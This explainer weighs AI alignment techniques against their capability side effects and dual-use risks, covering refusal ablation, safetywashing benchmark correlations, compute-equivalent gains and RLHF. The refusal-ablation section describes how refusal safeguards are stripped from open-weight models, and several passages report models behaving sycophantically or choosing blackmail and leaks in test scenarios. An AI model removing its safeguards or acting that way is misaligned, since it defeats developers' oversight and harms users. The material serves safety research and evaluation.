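# Which AI alignment techniques also make systems more capable or easier to misuse

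## The judgement to be made and the terms it needs

AI alignment is research on how to make AI systems behave as their developers or users intend. An alignment technique is a method for producing that behaviour or checking whether a system shows it. Many of these techniques also have other effects. Some make AI systems more capable or more useful, which is called a capability side effect (often "capability externality" in the research literature). Some are dual use, meaning they can be used for harm as well as protection. Anyone deciding whether to fund, publish or deploy a technique therefore has to judge whether its safety benefit justifies the added capability or potential for misuse.

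Research on how chat models refuse requests is a good example. In refusal training, developers train a model to decline requests they consider harmful. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 publicly available chat models and found in each one a single pattern of internal activity on which refusal depended. When they deleted this pattern, a technique called refusal ablation, the models mostly stopped refusing and lost little of their other ability. Funders of AI safety research paid for the work, which grew out of two mentoring programmes for newcomers to the field. Hobbyists call the technique abliteration and use it to publish versions of well-known models that no longer refuse. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) reports 3,471 original models with refusals removed by any method, and 8,164 repackaged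 copies, on the sharing site Hugging Face between January 2024 and early March 2026.

It is hard to say how much of the responsibility belongs to the study. People can also remove refusals by retraining a model on suitable examples. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), a survey of the same site, dates the growth in models with refusals removed from April 2023, more than a year before the study came out. Arditi and colleagues wrote that their method "marginally lowers the bar" for something already possible. On the other hand, 10a Labs found that the number of new originals rose from about 89 a month to about 338 after a programmer packaged refusal ablation as a one-command tool in late 2025. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) has since reported distinct patterns for different kinds of refusal.

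### How developers build a language model

A language model is a large neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights or parameters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts, divides the development of a language model into stages, and safety work can take place during most of them.

Developers first gather text from across the internet and filter it. In pretraining, they train the network to predict this text piece by piece, adjusting its weights when it predicts badly. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which has absorbed a great deal of information but mostly just continues whatever text it receives. To make a model safer, developers can leave dangerous material out of the training text. The report cites evidence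 that this works ten times better against later harmful retraining than defences added afterwards, though the model may lose useful abilities too. The performance a model loses in becoming safer is called an alignment tax, which is negative if performance improves instead.

Fine-tuning continues the training on a much smaller set of chosen examples, such as sample conversations, so that the model answers a question instead of continuing it. Feedback training usually comes next. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers, a second network called a reward model learns to predict which answers they prefer, and its scores guide further training of the first network. Some developers replace much of the human judgement with written principles. Refusal training uses the same tools, with examples of polite refusals or rewards for declining. Developers also use these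 tools for much work unrelated to safety, such as rewarding models for correct answers in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the result.

Before releasing the model, the developer adds hidden instructions that set its role and limits, and separate filters that check requests and answers and block some of them. *Position* (Ball and Hackemann, 2026) compares these controls with those applied during training, by the resources they take and how deeply they change the model. Filtering the pretraining data takes enormous resources and changes what the model knows. Fine-tuning and feedback training take fewer resources, but other people can later train their effects away. Hidden instructions and filters take few resources, are easy to revise, and leave the model itself unchanged.

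Researchers can also work with a finished model's activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes text. A probe is a small classifier that detects a concept from the activations. Steering changes the model's behaviour by altering the activations, without changing the written instructions. Both require access to the model's internals.

### Who has access to what

What people can do with a technique, or against it, depends on how much of the model they can reach.

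| Actor | What the actor can reach | What the actor can change | What control the developer keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat user | A chat window, or an API (a connection for other software) | The wording of requests | Can update filters, watch use and cut off access |
| Fine-tuning customer | The developer's own retraining service | Some of the model's behaviour, through extra examples | Much the same, and can also screen the examples |
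| Holder of open weights | A full copy of the weights | Anything in the model, including its refusals | None over existing copies |
| Developer | Training data, weights and surrounding software | Every stage | Full |

An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download and modify. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) treats such a release as irreversible, because the developer can no longer see or influence what happens to the copies. Sites like Hugging Face can take a model down, which deters casual users, but a determined person can still get a copy from someone else. Safeguards that depend on a filter around the model don't work here, because anyone with a copy can run it without the filter.

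The rows are not fully separate. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, attackers may be able to study an open-weight model to find flaws in similar closed ones. Rivals can copy part of a closed model's ability by training a cheaper model on its answers. A thief who stole closed weights would move to the third row, although according to the report, there were no known confirmed public cases as of December 2025. A government that holds no weights may still decide what a model will discuss, since states can use the law to make developers do this for them, as Ball and Hackemann point out.

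### Four side effects that people confuse

A technique can raise measured ability, meaning the model's scores on tests of knowledge or reasoning. If a safety researcher finds a way to keep a system reliable on unfamiliar inputs, other developers will want it for ordinary products and will adopt it without the rest of the researcher's safety plan.

An alignment technique can also make a model more useful with little change in its test scores. A model that follows instructions well is easier to sell than an equally knowledgeable one that strays off topic, and sales attract investment, which pays for larger models. This effect is much harder to measure. Paul Christiano, who had worked on RLHF, discussed its impact in a 2023 post, *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. One commenter there guessed that ChatGPT had advanced AI capabilities as much as $10 billion of extra investment would have,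 and attributed most of that effect to RLHF. Another attributed the excitement to ChatGPT's free and convenient chat window.

The refusal study differs in that it reveals how to undo a safeguard but doesn't make any model more capable. The harm depends on who learns of the weakness and whether they have the model weights they would need to exploit it.

Finally, a technique can make a model obey whoever controls it. Ball and Hackemann call alignment methods "purpose-agnostic tools". The training that stops a model from giving bomb-making instructions can equally stop it from discussing a massacre or a banned opinion. Nobody has to break or leak anything, because the technique is working as intended. A more reliable technique is therefore more useful to someone with bad aims.

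These effects call for different responses. Holding back a paper may slow people who want to strip refusals from public models, but it does little to stop a developer who already has the method and intends to use it for censorship. A benchmark can show that a model's ability rose without detecting a change in what customers will pay for.

Charlie Steiner's 2023 essay *Some background for reasoning about dual-use alignment research* distinguishes three meanings of "dual use". The ordinary meaning covers things like nuclear technology, which can by itself produce electricity or bombs. Alignment researchers often use the term for any work that advances both alignment and capabilities, which is the same as work with a capability side effect. The third meaning, which interests Steiner most, is work that both good and bad later technologies will depend on. Whether such work helps or harms depends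 on what everyone else is doing, so it can't be judged from the technique alone.

### Whether alignment is itself a capability

All this assumes that we can distinguish safety gains from capability gains, which some people doubt. Steiner writes that "alignment is a type of capability", arguing that a brilliant system is useless if it does not do what its owner wants.

For example, an engineer might reward a house-cleaning robot for the number of dust particles it removes. But the owner also wants the vase unbroken and the papers left on the desk, and would never think to list every such wish. Nobody would let the robot into a house until engineers found a way to convey these wishes. Getting the robot to respect them is an alignment problem, and solving it also makes the robot useful enough to sell.

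If that is the general pattern, side effects are unavoidable, and a large one may be a sign that the technique works. Companies also have a strong commercial reason to do the research themselves, so a charity or public funder should ask what its money adds. Steiner finds some reassurance in the pattern, since a method good enough to make dangerous AI feasible should also be good enough to help build safe AI. The reassurance is only partial, because alignment that is adequate for today's products could make it profitable to build much larger systems before anyone knows how to align them.

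The opposing view separates what a system can do from what it is disposed to do. A model may be able to help design a chemical weapon and still reliably decline. Faster chips and better training algorithms raise ability but do not create that disposition. The market does not guarantee it either, because a highly competent system with no concern for anyone could be very profitable for as long as its owners kept it under control. On this view, some alignment work has little commercial value and will not get done unless someone pays for it for safety reasons. A funder who accepts this view should look for evidence that a technique changes the model's dispositions and does not only make it better at its tasks.

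Refusing to help with a weapon in 99,999 cases out of 100,000 seems to take skill as well as inclination, since a model that cannot recognise a disguised request will fail to refuse it, whatever its inclination. Skill and inclination are still different things, because a capable person can recognise a crime and commit it anyway.

The robot example is persuasive because the failures in it are obvious. Owners notice a broken vase and complain, so the manufacturer has a strong reason to fix the problem. The example is much weaker evidence about failures that are rare, or that a system shows only when nobody is checking. For a given technique, it therefore helps to know which failures it prevents, and whether customers would have noticed them and paid for a remedy. If they would have, the capability argument remains strong.

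### Four questions to ask of a technique

Judging what a technique changes requires comparing the same model with and without it, on ability and usefulness as well as safety. Steiner suggests asking, "Would other people like to use this too?" Steiner also worries less about research that makes existing products 5% better than about research that makes entirely new abilities possible.

The counterfactual effect of a piece of work is the difference it made compared with what would have happened without it. In the discussion under *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, a critic argued that if other people would have developed RLHF regardless, the safety researchers' work on it was neutral at best. The reply was that "doing things sooner and in a different way matters". That is surely correct, so the question becomes how much sooner RLHF arrived because of their work. The same reasoning applies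 to benefits. A funder who excuses harm as inevitable should not take full credit for safety benefits that were just as inevitable.

Steiner argues, using rough arithmetic, that a small group of safety researchers can matter even among the hundreds of thousands of people working on AI. About 50 papers at ICML 2022, a leading machine-learning conference, dealt with the robustness of neural networks, so one good paper was perhaps a fiftieth of that subfield's output for the year. Few of the 50 concerned the sort of robustness that very advanced systems would need, and Steiner guesses that the relevant group is equivalent to about ten people. Even if that guess is off, the size of the whole industry is plainly the wrong comparison for judging how much a safety researcher can contribute.

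Policymakers ask a similar question about open-weight models when they assess marginal risk, which is how much a release adds to the danger from existing models and other technologies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that a series of releases can each add little risk and still raise the total substantially.

*Who could remove, reverse or redirect the technique, and with what access?* Refusal training may hold up reasonably well against an ordinary chat user but fail against someone who has the weights. A censor inside the developer's company could redirect it by changing the list of subjects it covers. An assessment of a technique should therefore specify which actor it applies to.

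*How much does the technique improve safety?* A technique does not count as a safety improvement merely because safety researchers invented it. Christiano defends the early work on RLHF, but states in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* that such research is not automatically beneficial and has to address real alignment problems. Its benefit also has to outweigh any help it gives to dangerous capabilities. This is the idea behind differential progress, which means advancing safety faster than the capabilities that create the danger. In the refusal study, the edit itself protected nobody. The safety benefit came from the warning that refusal training gives little protection once the weights are public, and its size depends on whether developers and policymakers acted on that warning.

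## Measuring whether a safety method raises general ability

Larger models tend to do better on most tests, including many that developers use to report on safety. A company can therefore train a bigger model, publish a higher safety score and describe this as safety progress without having done any safety work. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) is named after this practice of presenting ability gains as safety gains. Ren and colleagues point out that this can happen without bad faith, since work from well-known safety teams gets the safety label by default and people applying for safety grants have a reason to describe ordinary ability research in safety terms.

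To find out which benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models) leave room for this, they measured how closely each safety benchmark follows general ability.

### How the correlation method works

The procedure has four steps.

1. Run a set of models on a set of ordinary ability tests. Ren and colleagues used 26 open-weight chat models and 12 tests, including school arithmetic, competition mathematics, medical exam questions and MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. The scores go into a table called the benchmark matrix, *B*, with a row for each model and a column for each test.
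2. Normalise each column, so that every test has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 across the models. Otherwise the tests with the widest spread of scores would dominate.
3. Find the first principal component of the matrix. This is the set of weights *w*, one per test, for which the weighted sum of scores varies most from model to model. The capability score of model *i* is that sum, Σⱼ *B*ᵢⱼ*w*ⱼ.
4. Run the same models on a safety benchmark, scored so that higher means safer, and calculate the Spearman correlation between the safety scores and the capability scores.

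The third step works only if a single number can summarize a dozen tests. For the chat models, this number captured 70.8% of the variation in all 12, and for a separate group of 27 base models, it captured 78.3%. *Benchmark correlations*, by the research group Epoch AI, later reported a similar pattern in the group's own collection of results. The median correlation was 0.79 between ability tests of the same kind and 0.68 between tests of different kinds.

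A Spearman correlation compares the order of the models on two measures and ignores the size of the gaps between their scores. For *n* models with no ties, the formula is ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)), where *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks.

Suppose five models with capability ranks 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 have ranks 1, 2, 3, 5, 4 on a safety benchmark. Only the last two have changed places, so the squared differences add up to 2, and ρ = 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. The capability ranking predicts the safety ranking almost perfectly. Now suppose the safety ranks are 3, 5, 1, 4, 2. The squared differences are 4, 9, 4, 0 and 9, which add up to 26, and ρ = 1 − 156/120 = −0.3. The more capable models tend to rank slightly lower on safety, but capability predicts little.

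Ren and colleagues write correlations as percentages, so 0.9 becomes 90%, and count anything below 40% as low. For comparison, their ability tests correlate with each other at 67.5% on average, and the mathematics sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college entrance exams, correlate at 81.5%. The 40% threshold is a convention, but a reasonable one, because it is about two standard deviations below the average for pairs of ability tests.

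### What the safety benchmarks turned out to measure

About half of the safety benchmarks had high correlations with ability. The table gives a selection for chat models.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability score |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA (multiple choice) | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers people would prefer in conversation | 78.7% |
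| GPQA | Graduate-level science questions | 77.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting prompts designed to get round refusals | −31.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful and power-seeking choices in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating back the answer a user favours | −66.8% |
| WMDP (biology) | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

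GPQA is a science exam, but it is on the list because researchers use it in experiments on scalable oversight, the supervision of systems that know more than their supervisors. Its scores correlate strongly with general ability, as one would expect.

The MT-Bench result is relevant to the claim that alignment is a type of capability. People prefer competent answers, so a benchmark based on their preferences gives competent models higher scores. Ren and colleagues conclude that common alignment benchmarks largely measure ability. They also found a 79.8% correlation between MT-Bench scores and training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. A developer could expect to raise this "alignment" score just by using more compute in training.

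ETHICS and MACHIAVELLI both concern moral behaviour, yet their correlations with general ability have opposite signs. ETHICS tests whether a model recognises what is wrong, while MACHIAVELLI measures how it acts when it could gain by doing wrong. This fits the view that skill and disposition are separate. But Ren and colleagues warn against predicting correlations from such distinctions without measuring them, and their results for image classifiers support the warning. Two tests of robustness had correlations of 97.9% for naturally confusing photographs and −41.8% for pictures that an attacker had subtly altered.

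The 40% threshold only detects positive correlations. A correlation of −87.5% is "low" in the sense that building a bigger model won't improve the score, but the correlation is still very strong. More capable models score worse because they know more that would help someone make a weapon. A method that removes this knowledge works against this trend, and the benchmark is well suited to showing whether it succeeds.

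Sometimes the choice of formula decides the result. A model is calibrated if it is right 70% of the time when it says it is 70% sure. Researchers often measure this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between stated confidence and what turned out to be true, for which lower is better. If *a*(*c*) is the share of answers that are right when the model states confidence *c*, the score for a model's chosen answers splits into two parts:

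Brier score = average of (*a*(*c*) − *c*)² + average of *a*(*c*)(1 − *a*(*c*))

The Brier score has two parts, the calibration error and a term that shrinks as the model becomes more accurate. Suppose one model is always 95% sure and right 95% of the time, while another is always 60% sure and right 60% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, but their Brier scores are 0.0475 and 0.24. On MMLU, Ren and colleagues found that the Brier score had a correlation of 95.5% with accuracy. When they used only the square root of the calibration error, the correlation fell to 20.1%.

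### What a correlation across models cannot show

The method grades benchmarks, so it doesn't directly measure a technique's effects. If someone adjusts how a model states its confidence and its accuracy stays the same, a change in its Brier score may well reflect calibration. The 95.5% correlation makes the Brier score misleading only for comparisons between different models. A technique might also improve a score that has a low correlation with ability while making the model better at mathematics, and the correlation would not show that improvement.

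A correlation between ability and safety scores also doesn't show that ability improves safety. Newer models generally have had both more compute and more safety work. If developers increase the two together, safety scores will rise with ability even where ability contributes nothing. Ren and colleagues' data suggest that safety work can shift a correlation considerably. For human-written jailbreaks, the correlation was −79.2% among base models, which have had little or no training to refuse, and −31.4% among chat models. The groups differ in other ways, but refusal training very likely explains some of the gap. A correlation therefore partly reflects what developers chose to work on in a given period.

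A low correlation doesn't mean a benchmark is good either, as Ren and colleagues say plainly. Scores from a random number generator would have almost no correlation with ability. A high correlation can also mislead, because Spearman's formula uses only ranks. If the weakest model scores 50% and the strongest 52%, the order may match ability exactly even though ability makes hardly any practical difference to the score, which leaves safety work plenty of room to raise it.

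Finally, small groups of models produce strong correlations by chance. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) compared two safety tests for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with software tools. Across seven models, they found a correlation of −0.64, which suggested that models good at one test would be bad at the other. Across 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. When they drew sets of seven at random from the 18, a quarter of the sets had a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction.

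### Whether the results hold for newer models

The models in *Safetywashing* date from 2024 or earlier, and the main analysis left out closed models. Wang and colleagues came closest to repeating the study on newer models. They measured ability with MMLU and GPQA, then compared it with how often a model avoided blackmail or leaking information in fictional scenarios and how well it resisted jailbreaks.

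Wang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.44 between ability and avoiding blackmail or leaks in 21 models, nearly all released in 2024 and 2025. After they added newer models, for a total of 40, it was −0.16. The correlation between ability and resisting jailbreaks rose from +0.08 to +0.34 with 41 models. Ren and colleagues had found a negative correlation for jailbreaks in chat models. The difference may be because developers of the strongest models have since put more work into resisting jailbreaks. But the evidence for a real change is weak, because the two studies used different tests and the margin of error for each shift in Wang and colleagues' data includes zero.

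The comparison between companies is more informative. Models with similar ability often had quite different safety scores, depending on who made them. After adjusting for ability, the developer's identity accounted for roughly a third of the remaining variation in avoiding blackmail or leaks, and more than half in resisting jailbreaks. The study can't identify what the companies did differently, and each contributed only a few models. Still, the pattern is hard to explain if safe behaviour simply comes with ability.

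Other studies of behaviour also find little connection. *PropensityBench* (2025) found a correlation of about 0.10 between models' safety and their standing on LMArena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) followed Google's Gemini models over eleven months. Between Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview, the score on GPQA's hardest questions rose from 62.1% to 91.9%, while the average sycophancy score barely changed (1.43 to 1.42). In the generation between them, the more capable Pro model was more sycophantic than the smaller Flash. So in this family sycophancy did not worsen steadily with ability, despite what the −66.8% might have suggested, but it did not go away either.

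*HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), which tests how models handle human rights in everyday situations, reports results for 15 recent models. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the benchmark's capability score but 0.09 points lower on its harm score, where higher is safer. GPT-6.1 Sol had the highest capability score by more than half a point, but its harm score was barely above that of Kimi K2.6, which scored over a point lower on capability.

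The newer studies don't contradict the high correlations in *Safetywashing*. Those came mainly from tests of knowledge and of what people prefer, whereas the newer studies mostly test what a model will do when given the chance to behave badly. *Safetywashing* already reported low or negative correlations for tests of that sort. The later work does cast doubt on any particular number, so a correlation from one set of models should be rechecked on the next generation.

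### Comparing one model before and after

To judge a technique, a tester has to compare two copies of the same model, one with the technique applied and one without. The tester gives both copies the same tests on tasks unrelated to the technique's purpose. The copies have the same size, developer and original training data, so none of these can explain a difference in their results.

*SEDATE* (2026), a recent example, presents a method that acts on a core set of neurons, the small computing units inside a network, to reduce aggressive output in several languages. To see whether the method affected general ability, the researchers tested seven models with and without it on five unrelated tasks: multilingual reading comprehension, judging whether one sentence follows from another, school arithmetic, finding answers in a passage, and summarising news. They used the same neurons and settings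 throughout, so they could not tune the method to protect the score on each task.

Like most such checks, this one is designed to detect an alignment tax, meaning a loss of general ability. To detect a gain, the tests must be hard enough to leave the model room to improve. School arithmetic would show almost nothing for a leading model of 2026. The tests should also cover the skills that the technique might strengthen. If a safety method trains a model to check its own reasoning, the obvious skills to test are mathematics and programming.

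If the technique involves extra training, the second copy should get an equal amount of ordinary training. Otherwise any improvement might come from the additional practice. Researchers should also track the length of the answers, because models often do better when they write out more reasoning. Epoch AI's 2025 analysis *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as much as its predecessor, even with extended reasoning turned off. If a safety technique raises scores only by making answers longer, letting the old model write more could have produced much of the same gain.

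Safety scores can also mislead. AgentHarm, a benchmark that asks agents to carry out harmful tasks, scores how much of each task they complete. Wang and colleagues note that a model that tries to do harm and fails therefore counts as safe. A technique that merely damaged the model would look like a success. Another benchmark, R-Judge, asks models to label records of agents' behaviour as safe or unsafe. Wang and colleagues calculated that a model answering "unsafe" every time would score 0.690 on its main measure, higher than five of the 21 real models they tested. Testers can easily catch both mistakes by also measuring ability and the handling of harmless cases. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) argues for measuring ability. It also draws its questions from several safety benchmarks and compares the results of two automatic evaluators to avoid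 relying on just one.

Ren and colleagues doubt that researchers will keep to a rule of holding the model constant. Once a benchmark becomes popular, researchers face strong pressure to improve the score by any means, and using a better model is the easiest. Their example is research on whether image classifiers can cope with blurred or noisy pictures, where early studies used measures that controlled for general ability but later ones gradually stopped using them. They prefer benchmarks whose design removes the effect of ability, as the calibration error does. That is good advice for public rankings, but a funder or reviewer judging a single technique can enforce the rule by rejecting results that lack the paired comparison.

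### Expressing the gain as extra training compute

If the comparison shows that a safety technique adds three points on a mathematics test, it's hard to know whether that is a lot, or how it compares with five points on a reading test. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) converts such gains into a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. This is the factor by which developers would have to increase training compute to get the same improvement without the technique.

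The compute-equivalent gain compares two models trained with the same compute *C*, one with the technique and one without. Evaluators score both models on a test, then estimate *C*′, the compute that an unmodified model would need to match the score of the model with the technique. The gain is *C*′/*C*. A value of 5 means that the technique raised the score as much as five times the training compute would have. A value of 1 means no effect on ability, and a value below 1 is an alignment tax.

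One method with safety uses has people grade each step of a model's reasoning, not just the final answer. One estimate of its effect on ability comes from systems that generate many solutions to a mathematics problem and use a second model to pick the best. Training the second model on step-by-step grades raised the success rate by about 8 percentage points. In the same experiments, about 200 times more compute had raised it by 20 points, from 52% to 72%. If each doubling of compute adds the same number of points, an 8-point gain corresponds to 200^(8/20), or roughly 8 times the compute.

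Most of the surveyed techniques had gains above 5 on at least one test, and many were above 20. The extra training typically cost less than 1% of the original training. This is a reason to take side effects seriously even in small safety projects, since a cheap change to a finished model can improve it as much as a far more expensive training run.

However, a single technique can have very different values on different tests. For InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained with human feedback, Davidson and colleagues estimated a gain of more than 3,900 when measured by how much people preferred its answers, and no gain on many standard language tests. They call the first figure overly optimistic because the training aimed to increase preference. A very large value can also mean that extra compute does little to improve scores on that test. The ratio is meaningless if no amount of compute would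 let an unmodified model do the task, as with tasks that require browsing the web.

Epoch AI later applied the measure to reasoning training, which rewards a model for working through problems at length. It compared OpenAI's o1 with GPT-4o, the model it probably came from, and found a gain of about 9 on GPQA. Across several tests and pairs of models, the central estimate was around 10, with a range from 1 to 100. These estimates include the benefit of longer thinking when answering, and they rely on guesses about which model was built from which. Even so, they suggest that a safety technique with a gain of 1.2 on a few tests adds little to ability compared with reasoning training, while one with a gain of 10 across many tests would be a major advance in ability.

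How much a technique raises ability can also depend on the size of the model. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) treats the gain from an improvement as a function of compute instead of a fixed number. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, was 7.9 times as efficient as the older LSTM design at a modest performance target and 29 times as efficient at a more demanding one. Many smaller improvements, by contrast, gave about the same gain at every size tested. A safety researcher who tries a technique only on a small model may therefore underestimate how much it raises the ability of a large one.

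Combining techniques can produce a smaller gain than multiplying their separate gains would predict. When Gundlach and colleagues combined several improvements, they measured a total gain of 7.9x, compared with a predicted 21.7x. A new safety technique may add much less than its published figure if the developer already uses methods that do a similar job, so the fairest baseline is the best model the developer could have built without the technique.

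A gain converted into compute can also be expressed as time. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the training compute of notable models has grown about 4.1-fold a year. At that rate, a technique with a gain of 4 on a wide range of tests would be worth about a year of growth in compute. The same conversion would greatly exaggerate the effect of a technique that helps on only one kind of problem.

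## Judging training on human feedback

Safety researchers at OpenAI developed RLHF for language models, and it later became part of ChatGPT, which many people credit with starting a race between Google and Microsoft. People have therefore argued about RLHF's side effects more than about those of most other alignment techniques. Researchers can measure fairly well how much RLHF raises a model's ability, but it is much harder to estimate how much sooner AI advanced because safety researchers worked on RLHF.

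### How the method works

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues set out the version of training on human feedback that later chat models followed. They started from GPT-3, an OpenAI base model with up to 175 billion parameters, and produced InstructGPT in three steps.

1. About 40 contractors wrote good answers to sample requests, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate them. This step used about 13,000 prompts.
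2. For each of about 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine answers from best to worst. A reward model learned to predict their preferences.
3. The fine-tuned model answered another 31,000 prompts. The reward model scored each answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the model towards answers with higher scores.

The reward model gives each answer *y* to a prompt *x* a single number, *r*(*x*, *y*). The Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula for paired comparisons, turns two such numbers into the probability that a person prefers answer *A* to answer *B*:

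P(*A* preferred to *B*) = σ(*r*(*x*, *A*) − *r*(*x*, *B*)), where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two points gives 88%. If people preferred answer *w* to answer *l*, the reward model's loss on that pair is

loss = −log σ(*r*(*x*, *w*) − *r*(*x*, *l*))

A reward model's loss on a pair of answers is 0.13 if it scores the preferred answer two points above the other, and 2.13 if it scores it two points below. Training reduces the average loss over all pairs, and a ranking of nine answers gives 36 pairs. The reward model can only be as good as the judgements it is trained on. The contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and reward models correctly predicted 69.6% of the choices made by contractors whose judgements were not in the training data.

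In the third step, the researchers maximise the average of

*r*(*x*, *y*) − β log(π(*y*|*x*) / π₀(*y*|*x*))

Here π(*y*|*x*) is the model's current probability of giving answer *y*, and π₀(*y*|*x*) is its probability before this step began. The second term is a penalty for drifting from the starting model, and β sets its strength. If an answer has become ten times as likely, the logarithm is 2.3, so with β = 0.1 the penalty cancels 0.23 points of the answer's reward. Without the penalty, the model can drift towards odd text that the reward model overrates.

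The formula's ideal solution gives each answer a probability proportional to π₀(*y*|*x*) × e^(*r*(*x*, *y*)/β). This changes how often the starting model's possible answers appear, but an answer it would never give stays at zero. Although real training only approximates this solution, it is a reason to expect RLHF to bring out existing ability more than it creates new ability.

*InstructionCP* (2024) lists several later methods that simplify the procedure, including direct preference optimisation, which trains on the comparisons without a separate reward model, and Kahneman-Tversky optimisation, which needs only each answer to be rated good or bad. Some developers now get the comparisons from another AI system instead of from people.

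### From Atari games to InstructGPT

Christiano first wrote about this approach in 2015 and began full-time work on it at OpenAI in 2017. According to *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano at first considered using simulated feedback, but Dario Amodei, then his manager, argued that real human feedback would be more convincing. In their 2017 paper, Christiano and colleagues applied the method to simple simulated robots and Atari games.

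At the time, most machine-learning researchers Christiano spoke to thought training on expensive human judgements was impractical. They therefore had little interest in the deeper problems it might have, such as how people could judge the actions of a system that knows more than they do. Christiano wanted a basic working version so that others would take up those problems.

A trial with language models in mid-2017 was not promising enough to expand. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving started a larger team, which finished its first language-model project in 2019. A follow-up on summarising text brought the method close to production quality. Ryan Lowe led the effort to apply it to OpenAI's products, which produced InstructGPT. Christiano had already left, at the start of 2021.

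### What InstructGPT gained and lost

Contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3 with 175 billion. At equal size, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. This fell to 71% when GPT-3's prompt included examples of how to respond, so prompting alone recovered part of the gain. The reinforcement learning run for the largest InstructGPT model took 60 petaflop/s-days of compute, less than 2% of the 3,640 used for GPT-3's original training.

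The test could have favoured InstructGPT, because many of the prompts came from people already using its early versions. Ouyang and colleagues therefore repeated it with prompts written for GPT-3 and with contractors who had supplied no training data, and got similar results. InstructGPT also invented information about half as often as GPT-3 (21% of the time against 41%) in tasks such as summarising, where the answer should contain only what is in the supplied text.

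RLHF initially made the model worse on several standard tests, including reading comprehension, common-sense reasoning and translation from French. Ouyang and colleagues tried to fix this by mixing some of the original training task, predicting ordinary text, into the reinforcement learning step. InstructGPT then did better than GPT-3 on the common-sense test but remained behind on translation and two reading tests. A stronger drift penalty worked less well, lowering the reward without fully restoring the reading scores.

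This contrast is why Davidson and colleagues found a very large compute-equivalent gain for InstructGPT when they measured it by people's preferences, but no gain on many standard tests.

### GPT-4 with and without human feedback

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) comes closer to the paired comparison a reviewer needs. OpenAI gave GPT-4 the multiple-choice parts of professional and school exams before and after RLHF. The base model averaged 73.7% and the RLHF model 74.0%. Scores on individual exams changed a good deal in both directions. Chemistry rose from 58.3% to 71.7%, while microeconomics fell from 90.0% to 76.7%. But the microeconomics exam had only 30 questions, so the fall amounts to four answers.

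RLHF also changed GPT-4's calibration, which was good on a sample of MMLU questions before the training and much poorer afterwards. This alignment tax also matters for safety, because the model's confidence is then a less reliable guide to which answers need checking.

On TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions, the base model scored only slightly higher than its predecessor, GPT-3.5. RLHF then raised its score sharply while its exam performance stayed the same, even though Ren and colleagues found that TruthfulQA scores closely follow general ability across different models.

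The prompts in the exam comparison included worked examples, so the base model could see what to do without understanding an instruction. OpenAI warned that written answers would be difficult to compare fairly because its method probably favours a model that follows instructions. The result is therefore evidence about knowledge and short reasoning, but it provides little evidence about long tasks that a model must carry out by itself.

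### New ability and ability made usable

Together, the formula, the GPT-3 prompting result and the exam scores suggest that RLHF mainly made existing ability easier to use. An expert could already get good work out of a base model by writing the right prompt, and after RLHF, someone without that skill could get it by asking a plain question.

This is still a large side effect, because most customers and most criminals are not experts in prompting. InstructGPT produced about 25% less toxic text than GPT-3 when asked to be respectful, but much more when asked to be toxic. Ouyang and colleagues called its tendency to follow harmful instructions perhaps its greatest limitation. A government could also use this tendency for censorship.

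The distinction is also less clear for hard problems. Suppose a base model finds the right proof once in a thousand attempts and nobody can tell which attempt is right. Training that makes it produce the proof every time has in practice added an ability. Preference training can do this only if the people or models comparing answers can identify the better one.

Developers have found a more direct way to improve hard reasoning. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a version called R1-Zero, which the Chinese company DeepSeek trained without human feedback, using rewards for answers that a computer could check. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) reports that this raised the score on AIME, a demanding school mathematics competition, from 15.6% to 71.0%, and a later version of DeepSeek's own figures puts R1-Zero at 77.9%. But R1-Zero's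 text was hard to read and mixed languages, and the model scored only 24.7% on AlpacaEval, an automated test that estimates which answers people would prefer.

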